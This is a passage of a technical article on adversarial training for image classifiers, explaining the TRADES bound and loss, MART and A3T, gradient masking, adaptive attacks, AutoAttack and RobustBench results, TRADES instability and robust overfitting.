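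$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{X'} \phi\big(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

The left side is the gap between the classifier's robust error and $R^*_{\text{nat}}$, the lowest natural error any classifier could achieve. The first term on the right depends only on clean inputs. In it, the function $\psi^{-1}$ converts the excess of the average surrogate loss $R_\phi(f)$ over its minimum into an error rate. For the hinge loss, $\psi^{-1}$ leaves the excess unchanged. The second term measures how far an attack within the budget can move the score from its clean value.

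The second term is at least as large as the boundary error. If some allowed change reverses the sign of the score, the product $f(X')f(X)$ is negative, and φ is at least 1 because the theorem assumes $\phi(0) \ge 1$. Every other input contributes zero or more, so the average is at least the share of inputs near the boundary.

This step counts all inputs near the boundary, whereas the boundary error includes only those the classifier gets right. This makes the bound looser, but the second term no longer depends on the true label. As a result, TRADES penalises changes to wrong predictions as well as right ones, which later became the main objection to the method.

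The second theorem shows that the bound is tight. For any gap between 0 and 1, there is a data distribution, a classifier and a λ for which the two sides of the bound are almost equal, so no better bound of this form can hold for all distributions and classifiers.

The proof that the TRADES bound is tight uses just two possible inputs and a classifier that labels both "negative", although "positive" is at least as likely. The classifier's label never changes, so its boundary error is zero, and a small enough λ makes the bound's second term arbitrarily small. The proof therefore shows only that the bound is tight in a case where all of the robust error is natural error. How closely the second term follows the boundary error of a real network remains open.

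Zhang and colleagues also measured the gap between the two sides of the bound on a real task, distinguishing handwritten 1s from 3s in MNIST, with the hinge loss and ε = 0.1. The gap was about 0.006 for every λ from 2 to 5, which they describe as very small. But the robust error was also only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the robust error.

### From the theorem to the loss

For several classes, TRADES minimises

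$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,L(\theta, x, y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\max_{x' \in x+S}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image. The second is a penalty on the largest change in the output that an attack can cause. It uses the KL divergence between the clean output $p$ and the attacked output $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

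which is zero when the two outputs are the same and positive otherwise. A larger $1/\lambda$ puts more weight on robustness. In the striped example, the best solution approaches the constant classifier as $1/\lambda$ grows and the striped classifier as it shrinks to zero.

Several steps between the theorem and this loss are heuristic. Zhang and colleagues leave out $\psi^{-1}$ to keep the implementation simple, and rely on λ to compensate. They also replace φ, which handles two classes, with a multi-class loss such as cross-entropy. In the theorem, λ divides the product of the scores inside φ, but in the multi-class loss it divides the whole penalty. Their formula uses the same loss in both terms, but the penalty is usually the KL divergence. For a fixed clean output, the KL divergence differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, so an attack that maximises either one finds the same images.

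The last approximation is PGD's search, which only estimates the maximum. The theorem motivates the two-part loss but doesn't guarantee an upper bound on the robust error of a network trained this way.

### The search for the attacked image

A TRADES update follows the same steps as a PGD training update but searches for the altered image differently. The search starts from the clean image plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, and each step increases the divergence between the model's outputs on the clean and altered images. The parameter update then uses the whole loss, computed on both the clean and altered images. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used ten steps of size 0.007 and a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255.

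The TRADES loss includes the maximum divergence between the model's outputs on clean and attacked images, so the search for attacked images raises this divergence rather than the loss on the true label. An earlier method, adversarial logit pairing, found attacked images by raising the loss on the label, then penalised the distance between the clean and attacked outputs. Since the TRADES penalty doesn't use labels, a trainer can also apply it to unlabelled images.

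The noise is necessary because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, at the clean image, so its gradient is also zero and the search would never move. Very little noise is enough, because the sign function turns even a tiny gradient into a full step. PGD training also starts at a random point but doesn't have to, because the loss on the label usually has a nonzero gradient at the clean image.

As a side effect, the search for divergence can settle on a change that does no harm. This can happen with the linear classifier from the earlier worked example, where the weights are $(2, -1)$, the input is $(0.5, 0.2)$ with a positive label, and the budget is 0.1. The gradient of the divergence is $(q - p)\,w$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of the true class before and after the change. If the noise lowers the score slightly, the search ends at (0.4, 0.3), the same corner that PGD finds,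 with a divergence of 0.0100. If the noise raises the score, the search ends at the opposite corner, (0.6, 0.1), with a divergence of 0.0092, and the classifier is more confident in the right answer than before.

When an attack can change the output substantially, harmful changes produce much more divergence than harmless ones. In a two-class problem, a fall in the true class's probability from 0.88 to 0.12 gives a divergence of 1.52, while a rise from 0.88 to 0.998 gives only 0.35. But a gradient search can still climb towards the smaller maximum if it starts where the true class's probability is above 0.88.

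### What TRADES achieved

Zhang and colleagues varied $1/\lambda$ on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, and tested each network with 20-step PGD:

| $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1.0 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2.0 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3.0 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5.0 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight increases, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 points and raises robust accuracy by 15, whereas raising it from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises robust accuracy by only 1. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, the same range of weights raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the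 trade-off is milder there because the task is easier.

Their main comparison on CIFAR-10 used WRN-34-10, a residual network with 34 layers, each ten times the usual width. The two columns on the right come from applying the decomposition to their accuracies. The boundary errors are minimum values, because a better attack might find more.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | Natural error | Boundary error |
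|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on output changes under random noise | 94.64% | 0.15% | 5.4% | 94.5% |
| PGD training | 87.30% | 47.04% | 12.7% | 40.3% |
| TRADES, $1/\lambda = 1$ | 88.64% | 49.14% | 11.4% | 39.5% |
| TRADES, $1/\lambda = 6$ | 84.92% | 56.61% | 15.1% | 28.3% |

With a weight of 6, TRADES had a natural error 2.4 points higher than PGD training but a boundary error 12 points lower. The first row comes from an older method that also penalised changes in the output, but used random noise where TRADES uses an attack. That method gave almost no protection, so how well the penalty works depends on the search for harmful changes to the input.

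A longer attack of 1,000 steps lowered the best accuracy only slightly, to 56.43%. Accuracy was 61.38% under DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. Stronger attacks have since lowered accuracy further. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, TRADES and PGD training had nearly equal accuracy under 40-step PGD, at 96.07% and 96.01%.

Zhang and colleagues also report that TRADES better resists attacks transferred from an ordinarily trained network, with 87.60% accuracy under attack compared with 84.39% for PGD training. Most of that gap existed before the attack, because the TRADES network in this test had a clean accuracy of 88.64% and the PGD-trained network had 85.49%. The attack lowered each network's accuracy by only about one point.

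It is also unclear how much of the improvement under white-box attack comes from the loss. According to *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, the TRADES code differs from a 2020 implementation of PGD training in its weight decay, the distribution of its random start, and how batch normalisation works while the attack runs. It also stops training one epoch (a full pass through the training data) after the learning rate falls. PGD training that stops early in the same way achieves the same gains as almost all the losses proposed up to then, including TRADES. Some of the 9.6-point difference between the two methods in the table therefore probably comes from training settings.

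TRADES also did well against attacks that its developers hadn't chosen. An entry based on it won the defence track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which drew about 2,000 submissions. The defences classified images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and attackers could see only the predicted labels. The organisers ran the competition's five best attacks on each defence and recorded the smallest change, in the ℓ2 norm, that produced an error. The average change was 11.41% larger for the TRADES entry than for the runner-up. This is good evidence of robustness to label-only attackers, who have far less information than white-box attackers.

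### Images that the network already gets wrong

Both PGD training and TRADES attack even the training images that the network already gets wrong without an attack, and it isn't obvious that this helps.

Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, tested whether misclassified and correctly classified training images affect robustness differently. They selected images that a network misclassified and an equal number that it classified correctly, then trained with one group left unperturbed. Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed reduced the final robust accuracy far more than doing the same with the correctly classified ones.

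Their method, Misclassification Aware adveRsarial Training (MART), therefore gives these images more weight in part of the loss.

### The MART loss

For one image with clean version $x$ and attacked version $x'$, the MART loss is

$$\text{BCE}\big(p_\theta(x'), y\big) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big) \cdot \big(1 - p_\theta(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here λ multiplies the penalty, whereas in TRADES it divides it.

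BCE stands for boosted cross-entropy, which adds a second term to the usual loss:

$$\text{BCE}\big(p_\theta(x'), y\big) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x') - \log\Big(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_\theta(k \mid x')\Big).$$

The extra term depends on the most probable wrong class, and it grows without limit as that class's probability approaches 1. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.4 on the attacked image. If one wrong class has the remaining 0.6, the extra term is 0.92. If six wrong classes have 0.1 each, it is 0.11. Ordinary cross-entropy is the same in both cases, although the network misclassifies the image only in the first. The extra term therefore pushes the network towards a wide margin between the true class and the most probable wrong class.

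The factor $1 - p_\theta(y \mid x)$ scales the penalty smoothly instead of sorting images strictly into correctly and incorrectly classified. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.95 on the clean image, the penalty has a weight of 0.05. If the probability is 0.1, the weight is 0.9, which is 18 times as large. A correct prediction with low confidence gets a weight in between.

MART has no cross-entropy term for the clean image, so the clean image affects the loss only through the penalty and its weight. MART searches for adversarial images the same way PGD training does, by raising the cross-entropy on the true label. The search therefore needs no noise to get started, but the penalty is applied to an image found by raising the cross-entropy rather than the penalty itself.

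MART is one of several methods that treat training images unequally. *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023) groups it with a method that adjusts each image's label during training, one that varies the number of attack steps per image, and one that weights each image by its estimated distance from the decision boundary.

### Objections and a later test

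In *A3T*, Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2022) argue that TRADES reinforces wrong predictions as much as right ones. If the network classifies a clean photograph of a cat as a dog, the penalty encourages it to classify the attacked version as a dog too. They argue that this makes the network less accurate on new data, and that MART has the same drawback. MART is worse in one respect, because its penalty has the most weight on misclassified images, but its boosted cross-entropy also pulls the attacked output towards the true label.

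A second objection concerns how PGD training and MART search for adversarial examples. The attack moves a correctly classified image towards the decision boundary and perhaps just past it, but it moves a misclassified image deeper into the wrong class. Suppose a linear classifier predicts "positive" when $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, so it misclassifies a positive input at (0.4, 0.4). With a budget of 0.1 per coordinate, the usual attack moves the input to (0.3, 0.3). The network then has to learn the right label at a point even further from the boundary. A large network can do this by bending its boundary around that one point, which overfits the training data.

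A3T, the method of Altinisik and colleagues, attacks the predicted label instead of the true one. The attack then moves the misclassified input to (0.5, 0.5), at the boundary, and the network still trains on it with the true label. Nothing changes for correctly classified images. They prove for linear models that their attack leaves a misclassified input no further from the boundary than the usual attack does. In their experiments on images, text and tabular data, A3T generalised better than earlier methods and was about as robust.

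Results from one-step training also support MART's premise. In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained networks using FGSM to attack all images, only the correctly classified ones, or only the misclassified ones, and left the rest unaltered. Attacking only the correctly classified images kept training stable but gave lower robust accuracy than attacking all of them. Attacking only the misclassified images also lowered robust accuracy and made training unstable.

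The instability is a known problem of one-step training called catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly collapses while clean accuracy hardly changes. Gui and colleagues found that when it set in, FGSM began to turn most of the misclassified images into ones the network classified correctly. Misclassified images matter for robustness in both kinds of training, but with a one-step attack they can also harm it.

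### The three losses on one image

Suppose there are three classes, with the true class first. The network's output is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on the clean image and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) on the attacked one, so the attack succeeds. Let the weight of the penalty be 6 in both TRADES and MART. The KL divergence between the two outputs is

$$0.7 \log\tfrac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2 \log\tfrac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.1 \log\tfrac{0.1}{0.1} = 0.2085.$$

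| Method | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | $-\log 0.4$ | 0.916 |
| TRADES | $-\log 0.7 + 6 \times 0.2085$ | 1.608 |
| MART | $-\log 0.4 - \log(1 - 0.5) + 6 \times 0.2085 \times 0.3$ | 1.985 |

These losses are on different scales, so their gradients are more informative than their sizes. The next table gives the rate at which a training update would change the true class's raw score (its value before the softmax) on each version of the image. A positive number means the update raises the score.

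| Method | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 0 | +0.60 |
| TRADES | −1.17 | +1.80 |
| MART | −0.18 | +1.54 |

PGD training acts only on the attacked image. TRADES raises the true class's score on that image three times as strongly, but lowers it on the clean image. The cross-entropy term pushes the clean score up by 0.30, while the penalty pushes it down by 1.47, because the network can also reduce the divergence by becoming less confident on the clean image. With a penalty weight $1/\lambda$ of 1 instead of 6, the two effects nearly cancel, and the clean score rises by 0.05. This is one way a larger $1/\lambda$ can reduce clean accuracy.

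MART's push on the attacked score comes from ordinary cross-entropy (0.60), the extra term in boosted cross-entropy (0.40) and the penalty (0.54). On the clean image, the penalty lowers the score by 0.44, but its weight shrinks as the network grows more confident in the true class, which adds 0.26 back. In a real network, both outputs depend on the same parameters, so an update for one also shifts the other. These numbers don't include that effect.

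The comparison also assumes that all three methods train on the same attacked image, but their searches might find different ones. The difference matters most when the network gets the clean image wrong. Suppose the clean output is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), again with the true class first. PGD training and MART search for a version of the image on which the true class gets less than 0.2. TRADES searches for any large change in the output, and may find a version with output (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), which the network classifies correctly. With a weight of 6, the TRADES update would then lower the true class's score on that version by 1.80, the effect Altinisik and colleagues object to, but raise it on the clean image by 2.15.

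## What stronger attacks found

Robust accuracy measured under a given attack is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a different attack might succeed on the images where the first one failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, since a single successful attack is enough to refute the defence.

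Combining attacks gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose that, out of 100 images, one attack fails on images 1 to 50 and another fails on images 31 to 80. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 50%, but the model classifies only images 31 to 50 correctly under both attacks, so its robust accuracy is at most 20%.

A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on a network's accuracy under attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested an MNIST network trained with such proofs in mind. The network classified 93.96% of the digits correctly under the attacks, and the proof guaranteed 93.32%, so the true figure lies between the two. PGD training, TRADES and MART come with no proof, so the evidence for their robustness depends on how hard researchers have tried to break them.

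### Defences that hid the gradient

A defence that makes the gradient of the loss useless will stop PGD even if adversarial examples are as common as before. This is called gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues looked for it in nine defences that were accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 and claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, within the threat models that the defences' developers had chosen.

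They found three ways in which a defence can mask its gradients, and a way around each:

- Some defences include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. The attacker runs the network as usual but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- Some defences are random, so a single gradient is a poor guide. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
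- Some defences run the input through a long loop of computations, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid differentiating through the loop.

Thermometer encoding is an example of the first kind. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its developers reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and 80% when they added adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues attacked it using a smooth approximation of the encoding and reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. PGD training without the encoding had 47% robust accuracy, so adding the encoding had made adversarial training worse, because the network had trained against a weak attack and couldn't resist a stronger one.

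The original evaluation already contained a warning. Adversarial examples transferred from another network had lowered the accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a white-box attack that does worse must be searching badly. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
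- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't help the attacker.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.

The two defences that didn't mask their gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues couldn't refute Mądry and colleagues' claims for PGD training. The other, cascade adversarial training, takes some training examples from attacks on an earlier network. It also held up, but the claims made for it were much weaker. Its accuracy was about 15% at ε = 0.015, a budget at which PGD training kept over 70%.

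### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, including Mądry, asked whether the newer defences were therefore more reliable. They chose thirteen from leading conferences to represent a variety of ideas, and circumvented all of them. Several of the tests used PGD training for comparison.

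One defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input then make the output jump, so the gradient at one point is a poor predictor of the loss nearby. Its developers claimed 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by estimating the average gradient from 20,000 random points around the image and using it for each step of the attack.

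Another defence, ME-Net, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. With adversarial training added, it kept 50% accuracy under an attack similar to the one its developers used. An attack that averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step lowered this to 32%. The same network design keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone.

In a third case, the original adaptive attack missed a weakness because of its loss function. The defence uses one adversarially trained detector per class and predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score. The attack was designed to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could do this by raising every detector's score equally, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues, who had initially expected this defence to hold, instead took each wrong class in turn and raised its score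 relative to the highest one. Robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, again below that of PGD training.

In all three cases, the developers added a new component to adversarial training and ended up with less protection than PGD training gives. This is probably because the new component weakened the search for adversarial examples during training, so the networks learned to resist only the examples that the weaker search could find.

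Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they tested. This makes thorough testing slow and its results hard to compare between papers.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a minimum test that anyone could run without adjusting it to the defence. They identified three common reasons PGD overestimates robustness: its step size is fixed, it usually maximises cross-entropy, and many papers use no other kind of attack. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

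Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which sets its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole perturbation set, and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

One version of Auto-PGD maximises cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the network's raw scores. Let $z_y$ be the score of the true class, and let $z_{\pi_1} \ge z_{\pi_2} \ge z_{\pi_3}$ be the three highest scores. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

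$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 5, 3 and 1, with the true class first. The probability of the true class is 0.87, and cross-entropy has a useful gradient. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but brings the probability so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of cross-entropy then becomes zero, and PGD can't update the input. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is −0.5 in both cases. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets one wrong class at a time and tries nine of them, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

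The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, rather than maximizing the loss within a size limit. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's output scores, so masked gradients don't affect it.

The next table shows the accuracy of five CIFAR-10 networks under each attack. Three use PGD training, TRADES and k-winners-take-all, and the other two come from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (2019) and *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2020). The last column shows the accuracy reported before AutoAttack.

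| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| PGD training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
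| TRADES | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% | 56.43% |

Every attack except the one using the DLR loss fails badly on at least one of the first three networks. The level-set network has the scaling problem described above, so the cross-entropy attack lowers its accuracy by less than 2 points from 81.30% on clean images, while the four attacks together lower it by 41 points. FAB has no effect on k-winners-take-all, leaving its accuracy at the clean value of 79.28%, but Square Attack does well there because it needs no gradient. On PGD training and TRADES, the three attacks that use gradients agree to within about two points, and Square Attack is weaker. This pattern is expected when nothing is masking the gradient.

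Square Attack matters more on MNIST, where it was the strongest of the four attacks, or tied for strongest, on all nine networks. It lowered a PGD-trained network's accuracy to 88.56% at ε = 0.3, compared with 90.57% for either version of Auto-PGD.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. For all but one, it measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and in more than a fifth of the cases the difference exceeded 10 percentage points. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had tested it with 180 restarts of a PGD variant. Several defences described as the best available were less robust than PGD training.

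### The three methods side by side

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by AutoAttack and by any stronger evaluation that researchers submit. It accepts only defences that have useful gradients, make no random choices and run no optimisation loop when they classify an image. The project's documentation, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, explains that defences breaking these rules often just make gradient attacks harder. These are some of the CIFAR-10 entries for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 as of April 2026:

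| Entry | Clean | Robust | Network | Additional training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% | WRN-34-10 | none |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | WRN-34-10 | none |
| MART | 87.50% | 56.29% | WRN-28-10 | yes |
| *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) | 89.69% | 59.53% | WRN-28-10 | yes |
| Highest-ranked entry | 93.68% | 73.71% | WRN-94-16 | 300 million synthetic images |

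Croce and Hein tested a PGD-trained network and list its reported robust accuracy as 47.04%, the same figure Zhang and colleagues gave for PGD training in their comparison. AutoAttack lowers this accuracy by 3 points. The network differs slightly from the wide network in the original paper, which had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD.

The TRADES entry has the same clean accuracy as the network in its paper, 84.92%, and its perturbation budget is 0.031, slightly below 8/255. Zhang and colleagues had measured 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 56.43% under 1,000 steps. Using fifty times as many steps had therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points, while a more varied set of attacks lowered it by another 3.35.

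TRADES beats PGD training by 9.6 points under 20-step PGD and by 9.0 under AutoAttack. Because the lead barely shrinks under the stronger attack, weak testing can't explain it, although differences in training settings may account for much of it.

The MART entry used additional training data, so its higher score doesn't show that MART is better than TRADES. A fairer comparison is with *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, which also used additional data and has the same network design. MART is behind it by 3.2 points on robust accuracy and 2.2 points on clean accuracy. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021), another method that gives some training images more weight than others, reaches 59.64% robust accuracy with the same design and additional data, at a budget of 0.031, almost the same as the unlabelled-data entry's 59.53%. These comparisons don't isolate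 the effect of the weighting, but they give no sign that it helps.

The four published defences at the bottom of the table have robust accuracies of 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%, compared with 0.0% for an ordinarily trained network. All four have clean accuracies of about 89% to 94%, higher than those of PGD training and TRADES.

The highest-ranked entry comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which used a much larger network as well as the synthetic images. The network's accuracy still drops by 20 points under changes that a viewer would barely notice. No entry in the April 2026 table dates from after 2024, so 73.71% may no longer be the best result.

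CIFAR-10 is also easier than ImageNet. Croce and Hein attacked a robust network on 1,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 4/255, half the budget used on CIFAR-10. The network had a clean accuracy of 63.4%, and they measured a robust accuracy of 27.6%, down from the 33.38% originally reported.

### When AutoAttack is too weak

Accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and further attacks have lowered the figures for some RobustBench entries. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to an already trained network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, enough to put it first on the leaderboard. An attack that replaced the operation with a smooth approximation, the technique Athalye and colleagues had introduced, reduced this to 73.10%. A defence built on differential equations fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attackers added examples transferred from the network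 it was based on. The leaderboard also flags results that AutoAttack marks as potentially unreliable, including the one for this defence.

Other researchers have tried to improve the standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses an algorithm to choose a combination of the attacks in AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein had combined by hand. Ma, Huang and Bailey (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, examined attacks that maximise the margin loss, which is the highest wrong class's score minus the true class's score. If one score's gradient is much larger than the other's, the attack follows it and may miss a better direction. Their own attack first works on the two scores separately. They found the problem in 6 of 17 defences and lowered the accuracy of those six by about 2% more than the best previous single attack had.

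Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, kept Auto-PGD as the search method but changed the loss. They had noticed that attacks on robust networks push images towards only a few wrong classes, such as "dog" for an image of a cat. Their loss, Jitter, rescales the network's scores and adds random noise to them so that the search explores more classes. It beat three older losses on all 19 networks they tested.

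One of those networks, credited to Wang and colleagues and trained with additional data, appears to be MART. Here it is next to the network from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*:

| Loss that the attack maximises | MART | Unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 61.82% | 61.73% |
| Carlini and Wagner's loss | 58.23% | 60.61% |
| DLR | 58.95% | 60.88% |
| Jitter | 57.58% | 60.08% |

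The two networks look equally robust under the cross-entropy attack, but MART is 2.5 points less accurate under Jitter. Switching from cross-entropy to Jitter lowers MART's accuracy by 4.2 points and the other network's by 1.7. Tests based on cross-entropy therefore overstate MART's robustness, though by far less than they did for the defences that collapsed.

### Overestimated robustness in TRADES

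Adversarial logit pairing, an earlier method with a penalty similar to that of TRADES, fell out of use after researchers found that it could mask gradients. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* that TRADES sometimes masks gradients too.

They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with a penalty weight $1/\lambda$ of 3. Two runs with identical settings but different random seeds gave these accuracies:

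| Run | Clean | 10-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable network scores higher than the other under PGD, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is only half as high. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers its accuracy far more than PGD does, a clear sign of gradient masking. Researchers commonly save the version of a network that scores best under PGD during training, which favours versions with masking.

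Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. With a learning rate of 0.1, they counted the following numbers of unstable runs out of ten:

| Penalty weight $1/\lambda$ | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A lower learning rate also helped. With a weight of 3 and batches of 128, all ten runs were unstable at a rate of 0.05 and none were at 0.01. Reducing the rate during training didn't prevent the instability at a weight of 1, where all three runs were unstable and averaged 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

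The number of classes also affects stability. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 256, one run out of six was unstable at a weight of 1, and none were at weights of 3 or 6. The TRADES network on RobustBench was trained on CIFAR-10 with a weight of 6, and Square Attack is weaker against it than the gradient attacks are, so there is no sign that this problem affects its 53.08%. The risk is greater when researchers use TRADES as a baseline with more classes or a smaller weight and test it only with PGD.

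To see when the masking began, Li and colleagues measured how much higher the loss could still go after PGD had stopped. If PGD ends at $x'$ and $g$ is the gradient of the loss there, the measure for an ℓ∞ budget is

$$\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1 - (x' - x)^\top g.$$

This is the largest further rise that a linear approximation at $x'$ predicts within the perturbation set. It is zero for the linear classifier in the earlier worked example, where PGD reached the worst corner. In the unstable run, it rose sharply at epoch 102, while accuracy under PGD barely changed.

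In the same epoch, the gradient of the KL penalty with respect to the network's parameters spiked repeatedly, while the gradient of the cross-entropy term stayed steady. In some epochs the network was more accurate on the attacked training images than on the clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues had seen much the same with FGSM. Li and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to the attack used in TRADES. A network can keep the divergence between its clean and attacked outputs small by becoming robust, or by reaching parameters at which gradient searches fail to find harmful changes.

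Some runs recovered on their own after a large parameter update, and their clean accuracy dipped briefly. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding random noise to the images in the first ten batches of an epoch if the measure had passed a threshold in the previous epoch. They also did not save a network while the measure was above the threshold. For the seeds that had been unstable, average accuracy under PGD fell from 27.6% to 24.5%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in regular runs.

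## Experiments on what raises or limits robust accuracy

The defences on RobustBench differ in loss function, network, data and length of training, often all at once, so the ranking doesn't show which of these made a model robust. Controlled experiments change one and keep the rest the same. The experiments described here train and test with the same norm and nearly always the same budget, so they measure how well a network resists the kind of attack it trained on.

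### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the original PGD training on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the learning rate first dropped. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images kept shrinking. They called this robust overfitting. In ordinary deep learning, fitting the training examples very closely does so little harm that people usually train for as long as they can.

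The decline appeared on every dataset they tried. These are the robust accuracies under ℓ∞ attacks:

| Dataset | Budget | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, the fall was smaller, from 71.6% to 68.9%.

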